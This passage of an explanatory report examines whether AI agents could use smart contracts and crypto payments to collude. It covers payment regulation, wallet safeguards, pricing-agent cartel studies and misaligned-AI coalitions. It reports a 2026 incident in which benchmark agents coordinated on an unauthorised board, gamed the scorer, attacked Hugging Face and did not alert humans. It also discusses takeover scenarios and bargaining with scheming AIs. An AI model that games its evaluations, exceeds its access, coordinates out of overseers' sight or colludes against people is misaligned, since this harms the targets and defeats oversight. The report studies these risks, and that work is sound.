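Prosecutors have charged Tornado Cash's developers instead. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of laundering 2.2 billion dollars and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted his colleague Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions.

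Storm's case depends partly on the difference between writing software and running it as a business. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that at an April 2026 hearing, the judge asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. The government says Storm deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers replied that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent.

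The judge did not rule at the hearing, and prosecutors asked for a retrial on the two undecided charges in October 2026. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* quotes a cryptocurrency lobbyist who expected the case to continue. But a senior Justice Department official has said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime and that the department would not approve new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that merely automates transactions between users.

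An operator that maintains an agent's contract and takes a share of its income would be in a position similar to Storm's. Liability is harder to assign if the agent writes, funds and runs the contract by itself. Allen and colleagues explain that US financial regulation has mainly targeted exchanges and other businesses that move money for customers, while leaving ordinary users alone. In 2019 the Treasury's financial crime bureau extended that category of business to mixers. If an agent runs a mixer and no person directs its transactions, it isn't clear whom regulators would treat as the operator.

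### New rules for agents that pay

Regulators took up this question in 2026 but do not seem to have put into force any binding rule for agents that make payments. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes an early September session where members of the U.S. Congress discussed agents and stablecoins. The outlet says the financial system still needs to know who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money.

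Britain has gone somewhat further. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering an agent's identity, what its user has authorised it to do, accountability and how payments are executed, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Albu (2026), in *Federal Reserve finalises FedNow intermediary rule*, notes that by early December the FCA had also set out its expectations for agentic AI in financial services.

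The rules for stablecoins are more advanced. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists a final rule under the act among the year's changes. Regulators are still deciding how to apply customer identification rules to stablecoins that pass through several wallets and exchanges, a problem covered in PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026). Because most agents pay in stablecoins, these rules will affect them even if the rules don't mention agents.

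### Safeguards and who would have to adopt them

Allen and colleagues argue that reputation is not enough to keep agents safe, because an agent gets a bad name only after it has done harm. They and Marino and Juels propose limits that would take effect earlier:

| Safeguard | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Spending limits and lists of approved payees | Operators and wallet companies |
| Approval by a person for large payments | Operators, stablecoin issuers and exchanges |
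| Circuit breakers that suspend an agent after unusual spending | Wallet companies and contract authors |
| Kill switches in contracts | Contract authors |
| Reversible transactions | Designers of tokens and blockchains |
| Tests before release | AI developers |

Spending limits are the easiest to introduce because operators want to protect their own money. Alqithami describes Turnkey, a company that keeps an agent's private key in a trusted execution environment. Before signing a payment, the service can check the amount, the recipient and how often the agent has paid. The agent never has the key, so it can't skip the check. If the limit is 50 USDC a day and the operator takes three days to notice a problem, the agent can lose at most 150 USDC. But the limit applies only to that wallet, and an agent might create another.

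For this reason, Marino and Juels want developers to test every agent before release, including those that are not supposed to have a wallet. They would treat the mere ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, a term safety researchers use for skills that could let an AI cause great harm. The tests would check whether an agent can learn to make payments on its own and whether it tends to create fraudulent contracts.

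With human co-signature, a person must sign a payment along with the agent. This gives the person a real veto, but only if they read what they sign. Someone who gets hundreds of requests a day may start to approve them without reading them, and Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might deceive people into doing so. A co-signature is therefore more useful for a few large payments than for x402 purchases that cost a few cents.

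A kill switch can undermine the purpose of a contract. Suppose two agents lock deposits, and somebody can shut down the contract and refund both. Let *k* be the chance that this happens before the contract can punish a defector. If it doesn't depend on what the agents did, the smallest sufficient deposit rises from 2/(*p* − *q*) to

*d* ≥ 2/[(1 − *k*)(*p* − *q*)].

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, each agent needs a deposit of about 5.7 instead of 2.9. If an operator can use the switch whenever its own agent is about to lose, no deposit is large enough. The switch would do less damage if it only paused the contract until several parties agreed on what to do with the money.

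Honest agents might accept a switch like that, but colluding agents would have no reason to include one. Safeguards against them therefore have to come from outsiders, mainly AI developers, hosts, stablecoin issuers and exchanges. Marino and Juels recommend limiting the new controls to agents so that the blockchain community will accept them. The anonymity they describe makes this difficult, because the ledger doesn't show which addresses belong to agents. Issuers and exchanges could instead require human approval for any unusual payment, but this would also inconvenience human customers.

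## Would pricing agents use smart contracts to run a cartel?

Pricing agents could use smart contracts to run a cartel, which is a group of competitors that limit competition, usually by keeping prices high, and share the extra profit. But a contract would give prosecutors written proof of the agreement, and some pricing agents keep prices high without a contract.

### What holds a cartel together

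*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) explains that firms that want to collude usually have to agree on a strategy, check that everyone follows it and punish those who don't. Collusion is easier to sustain when cheating is noticed quickly. In the data-cleaning example, the victim noticed a betrayal after one round, and a one-half chance of another round was enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If two shops' pricing agents have the same payoffs but the victim of a price cut takes four rounds to notice, the chance of another round has to be at least about 84 percent, because the cheater earns 5 four times before its profit falls to 1.

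Punishment can be hard to tell apart from ordinary competition. A shop that loses customers to a cheaper rival will often cut its price to win some of them back. Dorner contrasts this with costly punishment, in which a firm cuts its price further than its immediate interest justifies, to deter the rival from undercutting it again. Only costly punishment is strong evidence that firms are trying to collude.

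Collusion is explicit if firms communicate about their strategy, and tacit if they settle into it without communicating, for example because each has learned that the others respond to price cuts with deeper cuts. Firms that sign a smart contract to run a cartel are colluding explicitly.

### Schrepel's cartels on a blockchain

*Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) makes the most detailed legal argument, which is that smart contracts could help a cartel with all three tasks. In one of its hypothetical examples, five companies divide a market into territories and use contracts to keep one another out. In another, five companies have their selling prices uploaded to a blockchain automatically, so each can see what the others charge. In a third, four companies each pay ten tokens into a contract, which shares the tokens out according to how well each company keeps to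 the agreement and makes cheats pay in more. A stricter contract could expel any company that sells for 20 percent less than the agreed price for more than a week.

Schrepel expects a "visibility effect" that lets cartel members monitor each other. This should help cartels last, because in research he cites, about half ended because of internal conflicts, mostly after somebody cheated. He also expects an "opacity effect" that hides the cartel from the authorities, who see payments between addresses without knowing who made them or why. A later article by Schrepel (2023) compares smart contracts with law, since both can bind players who would otherwise not cooperate. Cartels especially need a substitute for law because no court will enforce their agreements.

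The visibility effect is the more convincing of the two, but it depends on truthful data. A company could upload the agreed price and give its best customers a secret rebate. A contract also can't detect why a price fell, so a company that sells off old stock cheaply could trigger the same penalty as one that is stealing customers. Schrepel recognizes that smart contracts adapt badly to market changes, and that cartels tend to become less stable after they punish a member.

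Schrepel overstates the opacity effect. He writes that only the parties to a transaction can decrypt it, but on an open ledger such as Ethereum, payments and contract code are public unless users take special steps to hide them. His other option is a private blockchain, which only members can read. Its owner can edit or delete records, so the members have to trust the owner not to alter them in its own favour. He says himself that a blockchain without permanent records is little more than an expensive version of ordinary cloud computing.

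### A ledger that helps newcomers and cartels

*Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2018) uses a mathematical model and reaches a more mixed conclusion. In the model, two established sellers always deliver what they sell. A third wants to enter the market, but buyers don't know whether it is honest or a fraud. In each period, buyers turn up with a fixed probability and choose the best offer.

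Without a blockchain, buyers in this model have to pay whether or not the goods arrive. If they distrust the newcomer enough, it never gets a customer. A smart contract lets the newcomer offer to be paid only if the goods arrive. A fraud would earn nothing from that offer, so making it proves that the newcomer is honest. Buyers then have three sellers to choose from and pay less.

The blockchain also makes it easier to collude. Without a blockchain, each seller in the model sees only its own customers. A seller that gets none can't tell whether there were no buyers or its partner secretly undercut it. To deter cheating, it has to start a price war in either case, so price wars sometimes happen when neither seller has cheated. Confirming deliveries on a blockchain requires contacting many participants, including the sellers. This lets the sellers learn whether there were any buyers, so they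 can start a price war only when one of them has cheated.

Suppose the established sellers are equally good, share their customers equally and respond to suspected cheating with a permanent price war. If buyers turn up in 60 percent of periods, Cong and He's formulas imply that collusion without a blockchain is stable only if the sellers value the next period's profit at 83 percent or more of the same profit today. With a blockchain, the threshold falls to 62.5 percent. If buyers turn up in only 40 percent of periods, even the most patient sellers can't collude this way without a blockchain, but with one they can if they value the next period's profit at about 71 percent or more of the same profit today.

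The sellers benefit from information that the blockchain spreads anyway, so they can collude without signing a contract with one another. Cong and He also consider an explicit cartel contract, which would take all the profit from a seller that served customers out of turn and give it to the others. It could sustain any form of collusion, however impatient the sellers are. But Cong and He think such contracts are easy to detect and that competition law can forbid them, so they treat tacit collusion as the more important problem. They suggest keeping the sellers who use a blockchain separate from the people who maintain its records.

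How much the blockchain adds depends on what sellers can already see. Online shops can read each other's posted prices every few minutes, so they would learn little from the blockchain. Companies that sell to other companies at negotiated prices would learn more, but they could also make a secret deal outside the blockchain. Cong and He mention this possibility but expect such deals to be impractical in many cases.

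Later work has tested these arguments only indirectly. Landis and Schwartzbach give a second formal example, an auction attack in which bidders collude because one of them has published a contract. Researchers have also studied how pricing agents behave without contracts, which at least shows how much room a contract would have to increase collusion.

### Early evidence that algorithms collude

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation and gradually shifts towards the best ones. Fish and colleagues later found high prices among agents built on language models, and harmless-looking phrases in the instructions changed how high the prices went. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025)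 also cites evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

It was less clear why the prices were high. Hadfield and Koh describe a study suggesting that learning programs may collude because they experiment too little. A program that has never properly tried a lower price doesn't find out that it would earn more. Forcing the programs to experiment pushed prices back toward the competitive level. High prices of this kind harm customers just as much, but the programs don't punish a seller for cutting its price, so a seller that tried a lower price could keep the extra profit.

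### Which agents punish a price cut?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test for this. They simulate a market with two sellers and copy it partway through. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for one period and leave everything else unchanged, including the random choices still to come. Any difference in the other seller's later prices between the two versions is then a response to the cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to charge 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full.

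A rival that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price, by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable. The agents they tested included Q-learners, small language models trained by reinforcement learning, and larger models that simply followed instructions. The Qwen3 results below come from the first of several training runs. On the profit scale, 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel.

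| Pricing agent | Profit | Rival's cut for each dollar | High prices enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | $1.30 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.10 | $0.00 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | $0.00 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercuts | 0.96 | $1.00 | Yes, in 4 of 9 training runs |
| gpt-oss-20b, no training on the game | 0.18 | $0.23 | No |
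| GPT-5.2, no training on the game | 0.27 | $1.01 | It punished, but reached high prices in only 2 of 8 sessions |

The pairs of agents in the third and fourth rows both charged about twice their costs and made the same profit. But the agents in the third row had only learned not to undercut, because their training partner always copied their price cuts. When two of them were paired, neither would have responded to a cut by the other. The agents in the fourth row had learned to match cuts, and they still did so when paired with a copy of themselves. Firms that bought the same pricing agent could therefore end up in an enforced cartel that nobody had planned.

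That enforcement was weak. The pair's prices were so high that a price cut of up to 5 percent was profitable even when the other agent matched it, while a 20 percent cut lost money. A price war, with prices below the competitive level, would have stopped the rival that often undercut, but none of the language models learned to start one on its own. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely to learn that it worked. When Tran and Yu forced the model to start a war in one of every ten responses, it learned to do so, though mostly in situations like those where they had forced it.

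Of the nine language models that priced without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from the way one seller's price followed the other's. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of punishment than it seemed, though Fish and colleagues' agents may still have been punishing.

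These markets had two sellers, and the trained models were tiny by current standards. Tran and Yu also warn that negotiation, longer memories or explicit coordination devices might allow collusion that their tests missed. A smart contract would be one such device.

### When the partner or the reward changes

A cartel also has to survive changes among its members. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Q-learners stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. Cahyono also tested whether language models behave the same way, but used a different task after attempts at a pricing experiment failed. Even new agents didn't start out competitive in those attempts, so Cahyono could not separate lasting collusion from ordinary behavior.

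In Cahyono's experiment, two agents check each other's computer code and accept or reject it. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs are always too long for the 200-character channel between them, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But correct verdicts earn points, and accepting usually earns the most. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept anyway. He saved the histories of 45 pairs, each right after the pair colluded for the second time, then replayed them with one thing changed.

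| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message that names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

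The figures measure how often both agents accepted. Collusion mostly continued after the reward stopped, but ended in every case when the agents lost their memories. When Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the new agent never accepted improperly, but the remaining agent still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the new agent usually learned to accept improperly too. Even when the new agent came from a different model family, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

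These results are weaker evidence about cartels than the word "collusion" suggests. The agents were bending a rule that made their task impossible, and when Cahyono let the complete logs through, they almost always rejected faulty work. Sellers in a cartel don't face such a rule, and each can gain by betraying the other. The experiment does suggest that replacing one agent may not end a shared habit, and that agents can keep such a habit going without a contract.

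### What a contract would add

A contract would be most clearly useful to agents like those in the third row of Tran and Yu's table, which keep prices high but would not punish a seller that cut its price. Cutting its price by 10 percent for one period earned a seller extra profit equal to 0.39 of its profit in a competitive period. Suppose a contract catches 80 percent of such cuts and wrongly punishes an honest seller 10 percent of the time. The deposit formula then requires 0.39/0.7, or about 0.56 of one period's competitive profit. If the cheater can undercut for ten periods before the contract acts, the deposit must be about ten times larger, but a profitable company could still afford it.

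A deposit would also let agents punish a cheater without a price war, which the trained agents couldn't do. In a price war, the punisher loses money along with the cheater, which is one reason agents rarely start one. A contract can take the cheater's deposit while everyone else keeps charging the high price. If an operator wiped its agent's memory or replaced the agent, the deposit and the terms would also remain in place, where the reset or new agent could find them.

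The contract would need an oracle to report prices, so it would work best for prices on public web pages, which rivals can already monitor. The threat of losing the money would also have to affect the agents' behavior. Cahyono's unexplained penalty had little effect, but it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, and the agents hadn't agreed to it. In CT-Bench and CoopEval, agents behaved differently under contracts they had agreed to, so a cartel contract might well influence them more than Cahyono's penalty did.

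Deposits can also discourage collusion. Cahyono cites an experiment in which robot-like agents colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught. An online marketplace could require such deposits from its sellers, although it would first need a way to prove collusion.

### A written agreement

The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Dorner (2021) explains that courts read this as a ban on agreements and usually look for evidence that the firms communicated. Two shops that each keep prices high because they expect the other to do the same generally don't break this law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave the practical reason that a court can't easily order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

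Network Law Review's *Blockchain-based collusion, NOT algorithmic collusion* names Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the European counterpart. Article 101 covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so European authorities can also act against some looser forms of coordination, but neither rule bans high prices in themselves.

A smart contract would therefore turn conduct that may be legal into a clear violation, and record it. Tran and Yu's agents left no agreement for a prosecutor to find. If their operators had used a contract, a prosecutor could show the agreed price, the penalty for undercutting, the date and the deposits, and would only have to link the addresses to the companies. Operators might say their agents signed without permission, and Dorner notes that responsibility is controversial when AI systems form a cartel without instructions.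 That defence would be weaker for an operator that had supplied the deposit and kept the profits.

The record would also give members a reason to betray the cartel. Many authorities offer leniency, reducing or waiving a company's punishment if it reports a cartel and hands over evidence. Authorities detect up to 80 percent of cartels in the EU this way, according to OECD figures that Schrepel cites. He expects blockchains to reduce such reports, because a cartel on a private blockchain could give each member only part of the evidence and delete the rest when it broke up, though he concedes that a single saved copy could still expose it. On an open ledger, every member would have a complete copy of the contract and could prove that it was genuine. The contract could punish a member for cutting prices but not for reporting the cartel confidentially, because it couldn't detect the report.

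It isn't clear whether any authority has found a cartel run by smart contract. Competition officials have known about the possibility since at least June 2018, when the OECD held a hearing on blockchains. *Is Blockchain the Death of Antitrust Law?* (Schrepel, 2018) was prepared for that hearing. *Antitrust Enforcement Needs an Upgrade to Combat Digital Tacit Collusion*, an article by the law firm Constantine Cannon, says that courts are already hearing claims about the anticompetitive use of blockchains, but it treats smart contracts as a problem that competition law has yet to deal with.

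Identifiable companies have easier options than a contract. They can let their agents find high prices by themselves, or buy the same pricing software. Dorner thinks that shared software which sets prices for competing firms may already justify new legislation. A contract would suit sellers that nobody can identify, especially agents that sell data or computing to other agents and take payment on-chain. These sellers have less to fear from prosecutors, and a contract can check any price that buyers pay through the ledger. But new sellers can easily enter such markets. If ten anonymous sellers agreed to double the price of a data feed, an eleventh could undercut them by offering to charge only on delivery, and the cartel could not penalize it because it would have paid no deposit.

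## Would AIs acting against human interests need contracts at all?

AIs acting against human interests often would not need contracts. Pricing agents can keep prices high without one, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack on a company without using money, deposits or any means of enforcing a promise. AIs with different goals would have more use for binding agreements, but smart contracts are worst at enforcing the terms those AIs would care about most.

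### Why rival AIs might want binding terms

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Two misaligned AIs from different companies may agree only that people are an obstacle to their goals.

Suppose ten such AIs plan something that people would stop if they knew about it. Any member could report the others in the hope of a reward. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the plan stays secret about 60 percent of the time. With a hundred members, it stays secret less than 1 percent of the time. The members would also have to divide what they gained. An AI that came to control most of the world's computers would have little reason to hand over the share it had promised, and no court could force it to.

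Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests how AIs might handle such problems without a human government. They could hold online polls to settle on a policy, pool money through cryptocurrency, and use cyberattacks to punish members that disobey. He imagines them starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then moving on to joint research, mutual protection and eventually taxes. He presents these as possibilities and gives no examples of them happening. In his scheme, cryptocurrency is used only to pool money, and members are kept in line by the threat of cyberattacks rather than the threat of losing a deposit.

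*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though all of them could gain. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that people don't want. The paper also lists seven risk factors, one of which is trouble with commitment and trust.

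Conflict among the members of a coalition of misaligned AIs could break it up. A commitment device that prevents this conflict would therefore help the AIs collude, so people who fear such a coalition have reason to keep rival AIs distrustful of one another.

### Copies and shared goals

Two copies of one model might not need a contract if they were superrational, with each expecting the other to choose as it does. In the data-cleaning example, let *r* be the chance that the other copy chooses the same way. An agent then gets an average of 3*r* if it cleans and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) if it does nothing, so cleaning is better when *r* is above 5/7 (about 71 percent).

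Not every agent would reason this way. An agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so an agent that considers only the effects of its own action will do nothing, however similar the copy is. The models that Wyse and colleagues tested behaved more like that agent, since many often broke promises to their own copies.

Shared goals are more dependable. Suppose each agent values a point for its partner as much as *w* points for itself. If the partner cleans, cleaning is worth 3 + 3*w* and doing nothing is worth 5, so the agent cleans if *w* is at least two thirds. If the partner does nothing, the agent cleans if *w* is at least one quarter. Above two thirds, then, both agents clean without a deposit or even a promise.

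Copies of a model don't necessarily want the same outcome. If each copy's goal is "I want to pass my test", a thousand copies have a thousand different goals. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay about bargaining with misaligned AIs, argues that successive misaligned models are also unlikely to share goals if training picks each model's goals more or less at random from the many that would produce good performance. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between models. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much the goals of misaligned models differ.

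### Messages, reputation and merger

Sometimes agents only need to know what the others will do. The table shows the payoffs when two AIs decide whether to join a common project. These payoffs are ten times those in a game Goldstein uses for a different question, whether two sides can keep a war limited.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays out | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

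This is a stag hunt, so A does best by joining if B joins. A will join if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B will. An ordinary message can make A that confident, although it isn't proof. An agent that plans to stay out has a reason to lie, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if its partner joins. But if it expects its partner to believe the message, it does even better by joining as promised.

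Reputation can replace a contract when agents recognise each other and meet often, as when they trade small favours. It may work less well for a plan to take power, because the agents might get only one attempt and the winner would have less need of a good reputation afterwards. Many AI systems also keep no memory from one task to the next, and developers replace models within months, so an agent would struggle to reward a partner for past loyalty.

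AIs would not need contracts if they could inspect each other and see that each would keep its promise. At present, an AI can at best prove which model it runs, not how that model will behave. More capable AIs might learn to predict each other's behaviour, but they would also need access to each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which competing companies guard closely.

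Finally, rival AIs could merge by building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals and handing everything over to it. There would then be no separate parties left to cheat each other. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor of this kind.

The difficulty comes earlier, when the AIs build the successor. Each AI has to trust that the others won't secretly bias it, and perhaps none of them knows how to give a new AI a chosen set of goals. *Making deals with early schemers* points out that if a company failed to align an AI, it isn't clear why that AI would do better with its own successor. The AI would have to work in secret and with fewer chances to test the result. It may also be unsure what it wants in the long run. A contract could pay for the computing, but it couldn't check whether the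 successor gave each goal the agreed weight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

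Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They began working together to find a general way to make the automated scorer accept a false success. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

Nobody had put an agent in charge, but one sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Agents also developed rules for shared tools. A piece of work could have an owner, and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal.

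These rules often worked. In one team, only the owner was supposed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, another agent looked up how long the group had waited in an earlier case. It announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed this. The owner thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent asked for consent before emailing an outside researcher and dropped the idea when another agent objected on ethical grounds.

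At other times the rules were little more than a formality. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD. Agents could complain about such breaches, but nobody had posted a deposit that they could confiscate.

### How agents kept their pledges

In the clearest pledges, agents volunteered to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others information about the scorer. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little of their computing budget left. Many recruits wrongly believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they thought they had little to lose by volunteering.

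One recruit promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds", and ended with "please honor commit". The recruit hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but after considering fairness and the value to the others, it decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

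Another agent announced a dangerous test and agreed to report back, but never did. Its record ends right after the experiment, so it seems to have carried out the test as promised and ended its own run by doing so. A third agent had invented one type of experiment and prepared an ambitious version for the end of its run. Minutes before finishing, it cancelled because it decided that the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its task. Appeals could persuade agents to make a sacrifice, but nothing forced them to.

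Explicit trades were rare. In one, an agent offered to watch over part of another's work in exchange for the same, and the other agreed. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, where agents benefit from the common effort while working only for themselves. They also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 as mentioning helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. An agent could have several motives.

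Identity caused more trouble than broken promises did. Anybody could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then started signing important messages with private keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published the matching public keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages. A signature shows who made a promise, as it does on a blockchain, but doesn't give the signer a reason to keep it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

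Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) calls the agents' willingness to help each other "peer altruism". A little altruism could have been enough for an agent to sacrifice its own chance of passing. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and giving it up would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes, while the others would gain three in total. It should volunteer even if it values another agent's pass at only one hundredth of its own.

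A reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating helped. This fits the information-sharing well, because one agent's success took nothing from another and sending a message took little effort. The sacrifices are harder to explain this way, since an agent that ended its own run early could gain nothing from what the others learned.

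Either way, the incident is mainly evidence about very similar agents. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter summary with the same title, identifies an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from one company, and the agents faced similar tasks and what they believed was the same obstacle. They had little reason to distrust each other and nothing to divide. There was also little that a contract could have held, because the agents were pursuing scores and computing budgets rather than money.

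No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach a person. The 1,200 agents were near-copies in similar situations, so their silence is closer to one observation repeated many times than to 1,200 independent choices, which would suggest that fewer than one in 400 agents would report such a plan. The investigators also relied on AI models for most of the reading, and they warn that these models were often unreliable. Most importantly, nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting, so the incident didn't test whether one could have persuaded some agents to report the others.

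### Would misaligned AIs side with each other or with people?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the joint successor, Consensus-1, takes control of the world and kills everyone. Buterin replied that people could defend themselves under certain conditions. One was that local authorities, not puppets of a single AI, would control the world's physical security.

In the online discussion that followed, a critic objected that even AIs with separate histories might all turn out to be misaligned, and could then overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another participant asked why the AIs would make that deal with each other when they could make one with people, who can make explicit offers. A single faction that sided with humans could expose all the rest.

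Paying AIs to report each other could turn a problem that a message could solve into a prisoner's dilemma, which messages alone cannot solve. Suppose A and B are each deciding whether to join a common project. If A joins, B gets 4 by joining too and 3 by staying out. If people pay 2 to an AI that stays out and reports a partner that joined, B gets 5 by betraying A, and A has the same incentive to betray B. To cooperate, the AIs would then need shared goals, a reputation to protect or a binding agreement.

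The critic gave several reasons to doubt that rewards would work. Capable AIs would probably find a way to communicate with each other. An ambitious AI might demand a large share of all future resources, and people seemed unlikely to make a credible offer of that much. And once AIs were far more capable than people, people might be unable to tell which faction was lying about the others.

The other participant replied that people were better placed than AIs to make promises, because people could use legal institutions that they meant to keep. Members of a conspiracy would have reason to distrust one another because they would be relying on lies and lawbreaking, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. Not every AI would want a large share, either. The critic accepted that an AI with modest wants might be content with a big bitcoin wallet. A few people could provide that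 without anyone else's consent.

The critic then said that even if a good offer could prevent a takeover, the chance that people would make it was below one half. AIs would also make mistakes, the critic argued, but developers would keep making them more capable until the mistakes stopped. The other participant largely conceded this point. The critic also expected the AIs to arrange for each to keep some power over the others after the takeover, instead of relying on promises. This would be a substitute for a contract, though it might be as hard to arrange as a trustworthy promise.

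Another argument that AIs would form a coalition is that they can communicate faster than people. They could exchange many offers in the time it takes a person to read one, so they could keep improving their deal while people waited for the next meeting. People who make this argument compare humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. But colonial powers often fought each other, and some peoples who chose their allies well fared better than others. The argument also depends on all the AIs being misaligned. If some were partly on the side of people, they could negotiate just as fast for people.

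### What people could offer

*Making deals with early schemers* describes an offer in more detail. It focuses on AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1 percent chance of ever controlling much of the future. Such an AI should expect its developer to replace it soon with a successor that may not care about its goals. In return for payment, it could reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and point out how other AIs collude.

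The essay illustrates the possible gains with invented probabilities:

| | People stay in control | Early AI takes over | Later AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI cooperates | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Early AI sabotages | 50% | 1% | 49% |

Suppose the early AI values resources in proportion to their amount and expects nothing from a later AI. Sabotage is then worth 1 percent of all future resources to it. If people promise it a share *s* and it thinks they will keep the promise with probability *c*, cooperation is worth 0.9*cs*. If it trusts them completely, a share of about 1.1 percent is enough. If it thinks there is only a 10 percent chance they will keep the promise, the share has to be about 11 percent. People would still gain from any share below about 44 percent, because the deal raises their chance of staying in control from 50 to 90 percent.

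If the early AI expects a later one to reward its sabotage with 5 percent of everything, people then need to offer 38 percent at the same level of trust. People have one advantage over the later AI because they already exist. The early AI can discuss terms with them now, but it can only guess what a future model would do.

An AI can't sue over a broken promise, so the essay proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would donate money for the AI's benefit, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side. People could also make their promise more believable by keeping smaller promises first and by spending real money on the arrangement before any deal. The essay is "tentatively optimistic" that people can overcome the credibility problem.

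They also describe good reasons for an AI to be suspicious. People break promises, especially when companies are racing each other. Developers sometimes train models on invented facts, so an AI may not be able to tell whether an offer is real. Negotiating is also risky for the AI because by default it forgets the conversation, while the company remembers everything the AI revealed.

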